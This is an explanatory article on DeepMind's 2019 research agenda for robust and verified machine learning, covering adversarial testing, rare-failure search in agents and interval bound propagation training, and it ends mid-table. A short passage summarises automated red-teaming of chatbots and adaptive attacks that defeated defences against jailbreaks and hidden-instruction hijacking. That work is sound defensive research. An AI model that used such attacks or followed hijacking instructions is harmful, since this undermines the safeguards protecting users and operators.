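# DeepMind's 2019 "Towards Robust and Verified AI" agenda: specification testing, robust training and formal verification

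## What DeepMind proposed in March 2019

"Towards Robust and Verified AI" is a research agenda for finding and removing faults in machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) published it as *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* on 28 March 2019, on the blog of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They also posted it on the DeepMind safety researchers' Medium blog as *Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification*, the title most commentators adopted.

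Pushmeet Kohli, Krishnamurthy (Dj) Dvijotham, Jonathan Uesato and Sven Gowal wrote "Towards Robust and Verified AI". With Chongli Qin, Robert Stanforth and Po-Sen Huang, they made up DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group. They combined the group's recent papers into a three-part programme: search for inputs on which a model misbehaves, train models to misbehave less, and prove that no misbehaviour remains. The group was still known by nearly the same name in 2021, when a speaker at Los Alamos National Laboratory credited joint work with the "Robust and Verified AI team at DeepMind".

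### Average performance and bugs

The models are neural networks, which take in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples.

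*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network small enough to follow by hand. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, feed two inner units. One unit computes x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂, each with negative values set to zero, and the output is the sum of the two. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give an output of 1. An image classifier works the same way on a much larger scale. It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit.

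Developers usually judge a classifier by the share of examples it gets right on a test set, which is held back from training. Kohli and colleagues object that this measures only average performance. To a programmer, a bug is any departure from the intended behaviour, however rare, and a model can score very well on average while still having bugs that no test image triggers.

DeepMind's example is a photograph of a three-toed sloth, which a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a small, calculated change to the pixels, the same classifier labels it a race car, also with more than 99% confidence. No pixel changes by more than 0.0078. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, too little for a person to notice. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make the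 model get it wrong. The largest change allowed to any one input value is called the perturbation radius, written ε. An ordinary test set would almost certainly never contain the altered sloth, so adding more ordinary images is a poor way to catch such errors.

### From intended behaviour to a formula

To look for bugs systematically, someone has to write the intended behaviour down. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, a paper from the same group, give the general form. Let f be the network, x an input and S the set of inputs that matter. A specification is a function F together with the demand that

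F(x, f(x)) ≤ 0 for every x in S.

A network violates the specification if F is positive anywhere in S. For the toy network, let S contain all pairs of inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the output must never exceed 2.5. Then F(x, f(x)) = f(x) − 2.5. The largest output on S is 2, so the network satisfies the specification.

For the sloth photograph, S is the set of all images in which every pixel is within ε of the original, and F is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit for "sloth". If F is at or below zero throughout S, no permitted change can give a wrong class a higher logit than "sloth". Kohli and colleagues also name safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures, fairness, and agreement with the laws of physics. For example, a model of a damped pendulum must never predict a gain in energy. They give no formula for fairness, which fits this form less easily. A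 rule that two loan applicants who differ only in sex must get the same answer compares two runs of the network, so it fits only if x stands for a pair of inputs, which Qin and colleagues allow.

The choice of S matters as much as the choice of F. Kohli and colleagues want proofs that cover "all possible inputs", but researchers usually check only a small region of radius ε around each of a few hundred or thousand test images. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that researchers use these regions because nobody has a formal description of the regions that matter. The check covers the worst case inside each region, but the headline figure is still an average, the share of sampled regions that pass, and it guarantees nothing about a new photograph that a user uploads.

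Athavale and colleagues pursue the stronger property, which they call global robustness. It requires that any two sufficiently similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, get the same label. No classifier that uses more than one label could meet this requirement literally, because somewhere two neighbouring inputs must lie on opposite sides of the line between classes. They therefore require agreement only where the network is highly confident about both inputs. Each proof still has to cover two runs of the network at once, which takes a lot of computation. Earlier tools for confidence-based global robustness handled 15 inner units. Theirs handles a network 500 units wide, while tools for the local property scale to thousands of units. The 2019 agenda concerned models with perhaps hundreds of millions of parameters.

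### How search, proof and training fit together

For a given F and S, the network is specification-consistent, meaning that it satisfies the specification on every input in S, exactly when the largest value of F on S is zero or less. Computing that value exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Researchers therefore look for lower and upper bounds on it.

An adversary is a procedure that searches for failures by approaching the maximum of F from below. It starts at some input, changes it slightly in whatever direction raises F, and repeats. Finding a single input with F above zero proves that the model violates the specification, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model satisfies it, since the search may have stalled before reaching a violation.

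Formal verification proves an upper limit on the network's output. In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, a June 2019 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli explained the idea using the room he was sitting in. The room contains infinitely many points, but four walls, a floor and a ceiling bound them all. A verifier likewise encloses the infinite set S in a simple shape and tracks that shape through the network. The resulting limit is usually higher than the true maximum. When Athavale and colleagues run a standard bounding method on their toy network, they obtain an upper limit of 3 for an output whose true maximum is 2. That limit is valid but too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.5.

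Applied to a whole test set, the two methods give a chain of inequalities:

share of inputs proved safe ≤ true share of safe inputs ≤ share on which no attack succeeds.

"Safe" here means that the model classifies the input correctly and keeps doing so under every allowed change. On the right-hand side, *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that a stronger attack breaks more images and so brings the upper limit closer to the truth. On the left, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a loose verifier undercounts the safe images. Researchers often state both limits in terms of error, which reverses them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), for example, adversarial examples give the lower limit on the error and proofs give the upper one.

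In a hypothetical example, a team tests a classifier on 1,000 images at a fixed ε. Its attacks break 300, including those the model already got wrong, and its verifier proves 640 safe. The true share of safe images is then between 64% and 70%, with 60 images undecided. If a better attack breaks 20 of those and a tighter verifier proves another 30 safe, the range narrows to between 67% and 68%, though the classifier has not changed. Either figure alone therefore partly reflects the quality of the tools. A team that ran only a weak attack might have reported that 95% of the images were safe, and Kohli and colleagues warn that many models that looked robust against weak adversaries scored essentially 0% against stronger ones.

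Of the three approaches, only training changes the classifier. The group's preferred technique, interval bound propagation, puts the kind of bound that verifiers use into the training objective, so the network learns to be safe in a way that is also easy to prove. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a trade-off between two ways of training for robustness. Training on adversarial examples minimizes a lower limit on the worst-case loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce), and tends to produce networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. Training on bounds minimizes an upper limit and produces networks that verifiers can handle, but these are often less accurate on ordinary images.

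That loss of accuracy bears on Kohli's claim in the interview that safety work is not a tax on the real business of building capable systems. He compared it to a seat belt, which hardly matters on a drive of one kilometre but makes a person more likely to complete a drive around the world. Wiblin added that nobody treats keeping a bridge standing as a separate speciality from building it, and Kohli agreed. Both comparisons suit products whose makers suffer when they fail, and Kohli allowed that an experiment or a proof of concept can do without such care. But giving up accuracy on ordinary images to obtain a proof looks very much like a tax, and Melis and colleagues were still working to reduce that loss seven years after the agenda appeared.

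### Two earlier frameworks

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry at Berkeley had called for verified AI three years before DeepMind did. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined the goal as AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements. The three came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of circuits and software, and they started with the inputs a verifier needs, which are a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. They found five obstacles: environments are hard to model, specifications are hard to write, learning systems keep changing, good training and test data are hard to generate, and verification tools do not scale.

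The DeepMind agenda is narrower. It addresses scale directly, and test data through the search for failures. It largely leaves aside systems that keep learning after deployment, and it uses the set S in place of a separate model of the environment. S is easy to write down for a photograph with a small allowance for noise. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could even list the variables such a model would need. Keeping to the easy case gave the DeepMind group something it could measure and improve from one paper to the next, but the measurement left out much of the difficulty of the real world.

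DeepMind also had its own framework, which divided technical safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* announced its publication by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini in 2018. *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adopted the same division. It used specification to mean defining a system's purpose, robustness to mean designing the system to withstand perturbations, and assurance to mean monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does. It placed both verification and worst-case performance under robustness.

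By that reckoning, most of the 2019 agenda is robustness work. The word "specification" is easy to misread, because in 2018 it meant the problem of saying what a system is for, and in 2019 it meant a finished statement to check a model against. MacSurfer's *Google's DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail*, a news report from the week of publication, recalled another distinction from DeepMind's earlier writing, between the ideal specification (the wish), the design specification (the objective that training optimises) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A formula F is the part of the wish that someone has managed to write down, and the three lines of work compare behaviour only with that part.

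### Four directions for later work

Kohli and colleagues closed with four directions where they hoped for progress. They wanted AI to help with evaluation and verification, because people will find it harder to design good tests by hand as models grow. As a first step, the group had trained a model to predict which situations would make an agent fail. They also wanted public tools that ordinary engineers could use, which would require some standardisation of the methods.

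Next, they wanted to extend the study of adversarial examples beyond small changes to images, to properties that matter directly in the world. But in 2026, Melis and colleagues still described a fixed limit on the change to each input value as the standard setting for this kind of training. The last direction was to learn specifications instead of writing them by hand, and the future of the approach depends on it more than on the other three.

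### Who writes the specification

Kohli and colleagues refer to properties that "the designer and users of the system" desire. In the interview, Kohli also mentioned the expectations of society. These groups may disagree, and the agenda contains no procedure for resolving their disagreements. That omission is forgivable in a technical programme, but it means that a "verified" system has been verified only against the properties somebody chose to specify.

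Even a flawless proof can be of little use if the specification is poorly chosen. A specification might require only that small perturbations don't change a classifier's answer. A network that labels every picture "sloth" satisfies it, so a sensible measure of robustness also requires the original answer to be right. A specification can also be too strict. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to ε = 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on pictures of a sloth and a race car. Choosing ε is a matter of judgement, as is deciding how serious different mistakes are. Qin and colleagues remark that a self-driving car's vision system may perhaps mistake a dog for a cat, but must not mistake a tree for another car.

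Some tasks may be impossible to specify mathematically. Seshia and colleagues gave the example of a module that distinguishes people from other objects, and advised specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. An engineer who cannot define "pedestrian" mathematically can still require the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This approach helps when the system's final behaviour is physical and measurable, but it is much less useful when the output is advice or an essay.

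When asked whether formal verification of useful systems would be possible, Kohli replied that "you can only verify what you can specify" and called specification the more critical problem. He said training examples are only a partial specification, because they give the right answer for some inputs and leave the system to fill in the rest. The 2019 post also acknowledges that correct behaviour is "often difficult to precisely state". It proposes building systems that start with partial human specifications and learn further ones from evaluative feedback, meaning people's judgements of what the system does.

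Rohin Shah, who then wrote a newsletter on AI safety, doubted that the history of software was as reassuring as Kohli thought. His example in *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* (2019) was traffic lights, where mistakes can be very serious but engineers can probably write down the safety constraints formally. With advanced AI, mistakes may be at least as serious, and nobody can write down the constraints formally. Shah considered this a difference in kind from earlier problems, whereas Kohli had described machine learning and ordinary software as facing the same underlying problem with different complications. Shah's argument is stronger here, because software verification succeeded largely where engineers could specify what they wanted, and Kohli conceded in the same interview that it is unclear what language anyone would use to write the specification for a system able to take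 on any task.

The proposed reply has since partly come true. Developers of language models routinely train them on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and often fit a second network to those judgements so that it can score new answers. The learned score is used as F, but it is not an authoritative specification, because the scoring network has bugs too. A proof that a model satisfies it would carry over all of its errors. Human judges also make mistakes, particularly on work they cannot easily follow. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety*, therefore includes a setting in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge.

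Others have continued to use formal methods. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. This restores the environment model that DeepMind's agenda lacked, but someone must still obtain the specification.

Shah, who now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that a single deployed model must satisfy "probably 100" constraints at once. He said that a change meant to improve one of them, such as safety, has unanticipated effects on others. The 2019 post mentioned "a list of specifications" but included little about what to do when they conflict.

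## Testing: searching for inputs on which a model fails

A search that finds no failures may have been too weak to find them. By early 2018, several research groups had published defences against adversarial examples, citing such searches as evidence that the defences worked. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) retested five of these defences and found that four had appeared robust almost entirely because they had been tested with weak attacks.

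### Obscurity

The true adversarial risk of a classifier is the worst loss that any change within ε can cause on a test image, averaged over all the images. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, it is the share of images that some permitted change can break. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so researchers report the risk they measured with one particular attack. Uesato and colleagues call the difference obscurity:

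obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured against one attack.

If permitted changes could make the model fail on 90 images in 100, but the attack finds such changes for only 25, the obscurity is 65 percentage points. Measured adversarial risk can only be too low, and testing more images doesn't correct it, whereas an ordinary test score can be too high or too low and gets closer to the true value as the test set grows.

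The standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the gradient to choose each step. The gradient measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the model's output. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the attack moves it back to the limit. The method fails when the gradient is missing or useless. A defence can ruin the gradient by rounding numbers or by passing the image through a very long calculation, without removing any adversarial examples.

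Some designers of defences tested them by attacking an undefended classifier and checking whether the resulting images also fooled the defended one. This is a poor test if the two classifiers are vulnerable to different changes to an image.

Uesato and colleagues used a gradient-free attack called SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It adds a faint random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the model's outputs on the two resulting images. The difference gives the slope in one direction, and averaging over many random patterns gives a direction for the next step. SPSA uses only the model's outputs, so it works on defences that have no usable gradient. When a usable gradient exists, SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based attacks.

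| Defence | Accuracy in the original type of test | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% | gradient-free |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | gradient-free |
| High-level guided denoiser | 75% | 0% | gradient-based |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | about 1% | gradient-based |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% | gradient-free |

The tests of PixelDefend and adversarial training used small pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection and changed each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The tests of the other three used photographs from the larger ImageNet collection and changed each pixel by up to 2 steps, about the size of the change that made the model classify the sloth as a race car.

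PixelDefend uses a statistical model of natural images to shift each picture towards more probable pixel values before classifying it. The gradient vanishes on its way back through that long calculation, so the gradient-free attack was needed. Ordinary projected gradient descent was enough to defeat the denoiser, a network that cleans an image before passing it to a classifier. Its designers had tested it with images made to fool the classifier alone, whereas Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network.

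The denoiser had recently won a competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, against more than 100 attacks whose makers did not know which defence they would face. That result and the 0% are both correct, because the denoiser protects only against attackers who don't know about it.

Tailoring the attack to the defence made just as much difference against a detector that used the same kind of image model as PixelDefend. The detector flagged pictures to which the model assigned a low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while raising false alarms on 1% of normal pictures. Uesato and colleagues then changed the attack to search for pictures that were both misclassified and probable under the model, and the detector caught none of them at the same setting.

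Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, was the exception. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA, compared with 47% under the older attack, projected gradient descent. SPSA broke only 0.2% of the images that projected gradient descent had failed to break. Two very different searches found nearly the same failures, which is some evidence that few others remain. Uesato and colleagues called this evidence "far from conclusive", and 47% is only an upper limit on the network's true accuracy under attack.

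They also recommend that designers ask, before running any attack, whether the test would find adversarial examples if the model had them. A test that uses only gradient-based attacks would not find them in a model whose defence blocks gradients.

### Failures too rare for random testing

Image classifiers fail readily under attack, but a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that testers never see it happen. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They wanted to find starting situations from which an agent fails and to estimate how often it fails overall.

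The adversary could choose only among starting conditions that the environment generates, such as the shape of a race track, and could not alter what the agent observed. Every failure it found could therefore also have happened by chance in normal use. The simulator recorded whether the car had crashed, so nobody had to judge the outcome.

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, or run, random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to produce one failure, but the chance of having seen no failure is still about 37% after 1/p episodes, 14% after 2/p and 5% after 3/p. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one accident caused by its self-driving car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that the car meets that standard, the company would need about 300 million test miles without an accident, and it might have to start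 again after each change to the software.

A model that predicts which situations are dangerous would help, but training it requires examples of failure. One agent in the study had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After training for roughly 275,000 episodes, it fell about once in every 110,000 episodes. Testing it on another 275,000 random episodes would yield two or three falls, far too few to train the predictor.

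Uesato and colleagues solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed more often. Training had already produced this data, so they didn't need to collect more. Each record holds the starting situation, the stage training had reached, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions (some training methods add noise to encourage exploration), and whether the agent failed. A network called the failure probability predictor learns to predict failure from the other entries. The 2019 post calls it an adversarial value function.

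A simplified case explains why old failures can be informative. Suppose the risk of failure is a product,

risk(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the starting situation x and h is the fallibility of version θ of the agent. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The final agent's h remains hard to learn, but an error there does little harm. It multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the riskiest situation is still ranked the riskiest.

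To find a failure, the method draws many starting situations at random (1,000 for driving, 10,000 for the humanoid), picks the one with the highest predicted risk and runs the agent from there. It repeats this with fresh draws until the agent fails. Predicting the risk of a situation takes far fewer resources than running an episode, so the filtering adds little to the search. Fresh draws also keep the method from repeatedly choosing a situation whose predicted risk is wrongly high.

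These are the medians for five agents in each setting:

| | Simulated driving | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | the car hits a wall | the body falls |
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

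Kohli and colleagues wrote in the 2019 post that the method detects "in minutes" failures that would have taken days to uncover. For the humanoid, this is true only if we exclude the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. With training included, the search took 76 minutes, which was still about 61 times faster than random testing.

Uesato and colleagues achieved part of the gain with a simpler method, replaying the exact situations in which the humanoid had fallen during training. This reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 10,000. For one of the five agents, however, the replay found no failure, because that agent had learned to handle every replayed situation. The predictor could recognise new situations that resembled the old ones, which reduced the median to 33 episodes.

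### From finding a failure to estimating a rate

Guided search favors situations where the agent is likely to fail, so its results don't show how often the agent would fail in ordinary use. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard statistical method. They tested risky situations more often than they occur naturally, then gave each failure in those situations less weight. They proved that the most precise estimate comes from sampling each situation in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of the agent's probability of failing in it.

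In an invented example, 99% of starting situations are easy and lead to failure once in 10,000 episodes, while 1% are hard and lead to failure once in 100. The overall failure rate is 0.0199%, so 10,000 random episodes produce about two failures. Under the square-root rule, the sampling weights are

easy: 0.99 × √0.0001 = 0.0099

hard: 0.01 × √0.01 = 0.0010.

Hard situations now make up about 9% of the tests instead of 1%, and 10,000 episodes produce about ten failures, nine from hard situations and one from an easy one. Because hard situations come up about nine times as often as before, each failure in one counts as only 0.11 of a failure, while each failure in an easy situation counts as 1.09. The weighted total is again about two, which gives the correct rate.

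The tester sees five times as many failures with the weighted method, but needs about 60% as many episodes as random testing to estimate the failure rate with the same precision, rather than a fifth as many. This is because half of the true failure rate comes from easy situations, where failures are still scarce. A tester who wanted only a single failure could run only hard situations and would find one about 50 times sooner than by random testing.

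The experiments showed the same pattern. Uesato and colleagues counted the episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. In driving, the guided method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are large, but much smaller than those for finding a single failure, which took about 200 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

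Better estimates also help in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided method picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so the last version would have been a poor choice. Falls were so rare by then that training received almost no signal to reduce them further.

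The method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may assign very low risk to the situations that cause it, and the method will hardly ever test them. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as no situation that can lead to failure has a predicted risk of exactly zero. But a company runs its test only once, so it would most likely miss the new failure and report too low a failure rate. In the rare case that the test did find the failure, the reported rate would be far too high.

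Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the guided method, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This guards against doing much worse than random testing alone, but it can't reveal a new failure that is too rare for random testing to find. In the simulators, they could check the guided estimates against 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Nobody could run that many episodes with a real car, so testers would have to take the assumption behind the guided method largely on trust. That assumption is least plausible when a system gains new abilities late in training, since these may bring new ways to fail.

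### Simple mazes and skilled agents

The group's other method for testing agents searches for failures without a predictor. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues describe it in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They tested agents that search for a goal in three-dimensional mazes, seeing only a first-person view. A program generates the mazes, and on average the agents matched human performance. The researchers searched for the maze layouts in which the agent earned the least reward. The search was derivative-free, like SPSA, so it used the scores from running the agent and didn't need a gradient through the simulator.

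The search found mazes in which the agents almost always failed to reach the goal. Kohli and colleagues report that random sampling almost never produces such mazes. They also removed many of the walls, which should have made the mazes easier, but the agents still failed, so difficulty is a poor explanation. Other agents failed on the same mazes, including some with very different network designs, which suggests a shared cause, perhaps a bias in the mazes they trained on.

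A simple maze on which the agent fails nearly every time is more useful to an engineer than a random list of failures, because the engineer can study and simplify it until the cause is clear. But the maze search doesn't measure how often the agent fails, because it looks for the worst layout it can find. The generator might produce that maze only once in a billion attempts, in which case it may not matter to anyone who uses the agent.

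Later researchers automated more of the diagnosis. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) looks for measurable features of an environment that separate an agent's successes from its failures. The success rate of one navigation agent, Uni-NaVid, differed by 37.3 percentage points depending on how much of the shortest route came before the target was visible. For another, DD-PPO, it differed by 28.5 points depending on the share of positions in the target's room from which the target is visible. The method then generates new environments around the agent's main weakness. A described weakness is easier to act on than a single maze where the agent fails, but the method can find only weaknesses that its list of features can express.

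Other work searched for opponents, rather than mazes, that make an agent fail. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a second agent learns to exploit a trained one in a shared environment. Agents trained against copies of themselves meet only similar opponents, so an adversary trained to exploit them can expose weaknesses that self-play misses. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) also gave the adversary access to the target's internal calculations. This produced stronger attacks than observing the target only from outside, both in a simulated football game and against GPT-2, an early language model.

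### Automated red-teaming of language models

Kohli and colleagues compared their approach to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but they also wanted to find failures that arise without an attacker. One of their hopes was that AI would help evaluate AI. This has largely happened for language models, where it is called automated red-teaming.

An early example from DeepMind is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022), in which one language model wrote questions for a chatbot and a trained classifier picked out the offensive replies. Perez and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make the question-writer better at provoking such replies. In the terms of the 2019 agenda, the set S contains the questions people might ask, the classifier's score serves as the specification F, and the question-writer is the adversary.

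Each piece is harder with text. A sentence can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, so there is no obvious ε and no small region to search. A search for high classifier scores will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the chatbot's. A question-writer rewarded only for causing failures also tends to repeat one trick that works, so a thousand failures may all be variants of one.

Automated red-teaming usually produces a collection of failures without weighting them to estimate a failure rate. That rate matters a lot for a widely used product. A chatbot that fails on one request in 10 million and answers a billion requests a day will fail about 100 times a day, but a test of 10,000 random requests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures.

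Testing defences with weak attacks has remained a problem too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested recent defences meant to stop users from getting a language model to break its rules, or to stop hidden instructions in a document from hijacking it. The designers had mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks, and many had reported that almost none succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, as Uesato and colleagues had done with image classifiers seven years earlier, and defeated most of them.

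## Training: putting the specification into the loss

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against a new attack, although it was the only defence that remained effective when Uesato and colleagues retested five. At each training step, an attack searches for a nearby local maximum of the loss, and training then reduces the loss there. The permitted region may contain a higher maximum elsewhere, which a different attack may find.

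Melis and colleagues trained one such network that withstood a strong set of attacks on 42% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 8/255. They then ran a modern verifier on ten images with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and it proved none of them safe.

Training on an upper bound avoids this problem, but the bound must be quick to compute, because training recalculates it for every image at every step. In DeepMind's first attempt, *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (May 2018), Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues trained a second network, the verifier, alongside the classifier. The verifier supplied numbers for a formula that gives a valid bound whatever numbers are used, so a badly trained verifier makes the bound looser but never false. The method gave the first non-trivial guarantees for CIFAR-10.

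Five months later, the group got better results on CIFAR-10 without the second network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used one of the crudest bounds available and trained the classifier to work well with it.

### How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for every value through the network, layer by layer. At the input, each pixel lies between its original value minus ε and its original value plus ε. It is convenient to write each range as a centre μ and a radius r. For a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds constants b, the new centre and radius are

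μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| means that every weight is made positive. A negative weight reverses the direction of a change but doesn't make it any smaller, so every weight adds to the radius. The next step is usually an increasing function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An increasing function keeps the limits in order, so it is enough to apply it to the lower limit and the upper limit separately.

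A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows both rules at work. It has two inner units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the specification is

v = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5 ≤ 0.

The input has centre 0 and radius 1. The weights into the two units are 1 and −1, so each unit receives a value between −1 and 1. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1, which has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The centre of v is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5 and its radius is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so its upper limit is +0.5 and the proof fails.

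Yet the network satisfies the specification. The sum h₁ + h₂ is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1, so the true maximum of v is −0.5. The interval calculation treats the two units as independent and allows both to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

Now suppose training shrinks both output weights from 1 to 0.7. The upper limit becomes 0.7 + 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the proof succeeds. With output weights of w, the limit is 2w − 1.5, so gradient descent on this limit always reduces w, and any w up to 0.75 is small enough. Training can therefore adapt a network to a bound that would be useless on an arbitrary network.

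After training, the network outputs 0.7|x| − 1.5 instead of |x| − 1.5. If the task called for the original function, the output is now wrong by up to 0.3. The original network already met the specification, but the crude method could not prove it. Training made the network less accurate only so that the method could.

### From the bound to a loss

For a classifier, the last layer produces a range for each logit. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits from these ranges by taking the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class still has the highest value, no change within ε can alter the answer. For example, if the logit for the correct class, "sloth", lies between 2 and 5 and the logit for "race car" lies between −1 and 1.5, the worst-case logits are 2 and 1.5, so no change within ε can make the classifier choose "race car"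 over "sloth".

The training loss combines two penalties:

L = κ · L_fit + (1 − κ) · L_spec.

L_fit is the ordinary classification penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. L_spec is the same penalty computed from the worst-case logits, and κ sets the balance between them. If the network gives the unaltered sloth image logits of 3.5 and 0.3, L_fit is 0.04 and L_spec is 0.47. With κ at 0.5, the loss is about 0.26. Most of the loss comes from L_spec even though the image is already provably safe, so training keeps widening the margin.

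Training starts with ε at 0 and κ at 1. When ε is 0, the ranges have no width, the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones, and the network learns only to classify. Gowal and colleagues then raise ε gradually, which they found necessary for stable training. In a network that has not yet adapted, the ranges can become very wide after several layers. An easy way to narrow them is to shrink the weights until every image gets the same answer, but a network that does this is useless, even though it is perfectly robust. Lowering κ slowly to 0.5 gave better accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the network trained normally for the first 10,000 of 350,000 steps, and ε and κ changed over the next 150,000.

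Gowal and colleagues trained networks at a larger ε than they used in testing because those networks generalised better. For the test at 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained the network at 0.4. They also bounded the difference between two logits directly instead of bounding each logit and subtracting. This cut the verified error rate of a small MNIST network by about half a percentage point.

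Computing the bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with normal training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training. A method by Eric Wong and colleagues that uses a more elaborate bound took two minutes.

### The results and their price

The verified error rate is the share of test images that the verifier can't prove safe. Gowal and colleagues report these results, where a dash means that they could prove nothing better than 100%:

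| Images and ε | Training | Error on unaltered images | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | normal | 0.65% | 99.63% | – |
| | adversarial | 0.70% | 3.73% | – |
| | IBP | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 16.66% | 100% | 100% |
| | adversarial | 20.33% | 75.95% | – |
| | IBP | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | normal | 48.84% | 100% | – |
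| | adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | – |
| | IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

These figures are in the August 2019 revision of the paper, which came out after the DeepMind post. The post itself gives no percentages.

On MNIST, the true error of the IBP network must lie between 6.12% and 8.05%. The adversarially trained network has a lower error under attack, but its true error could be anything from 3.73% upwards.

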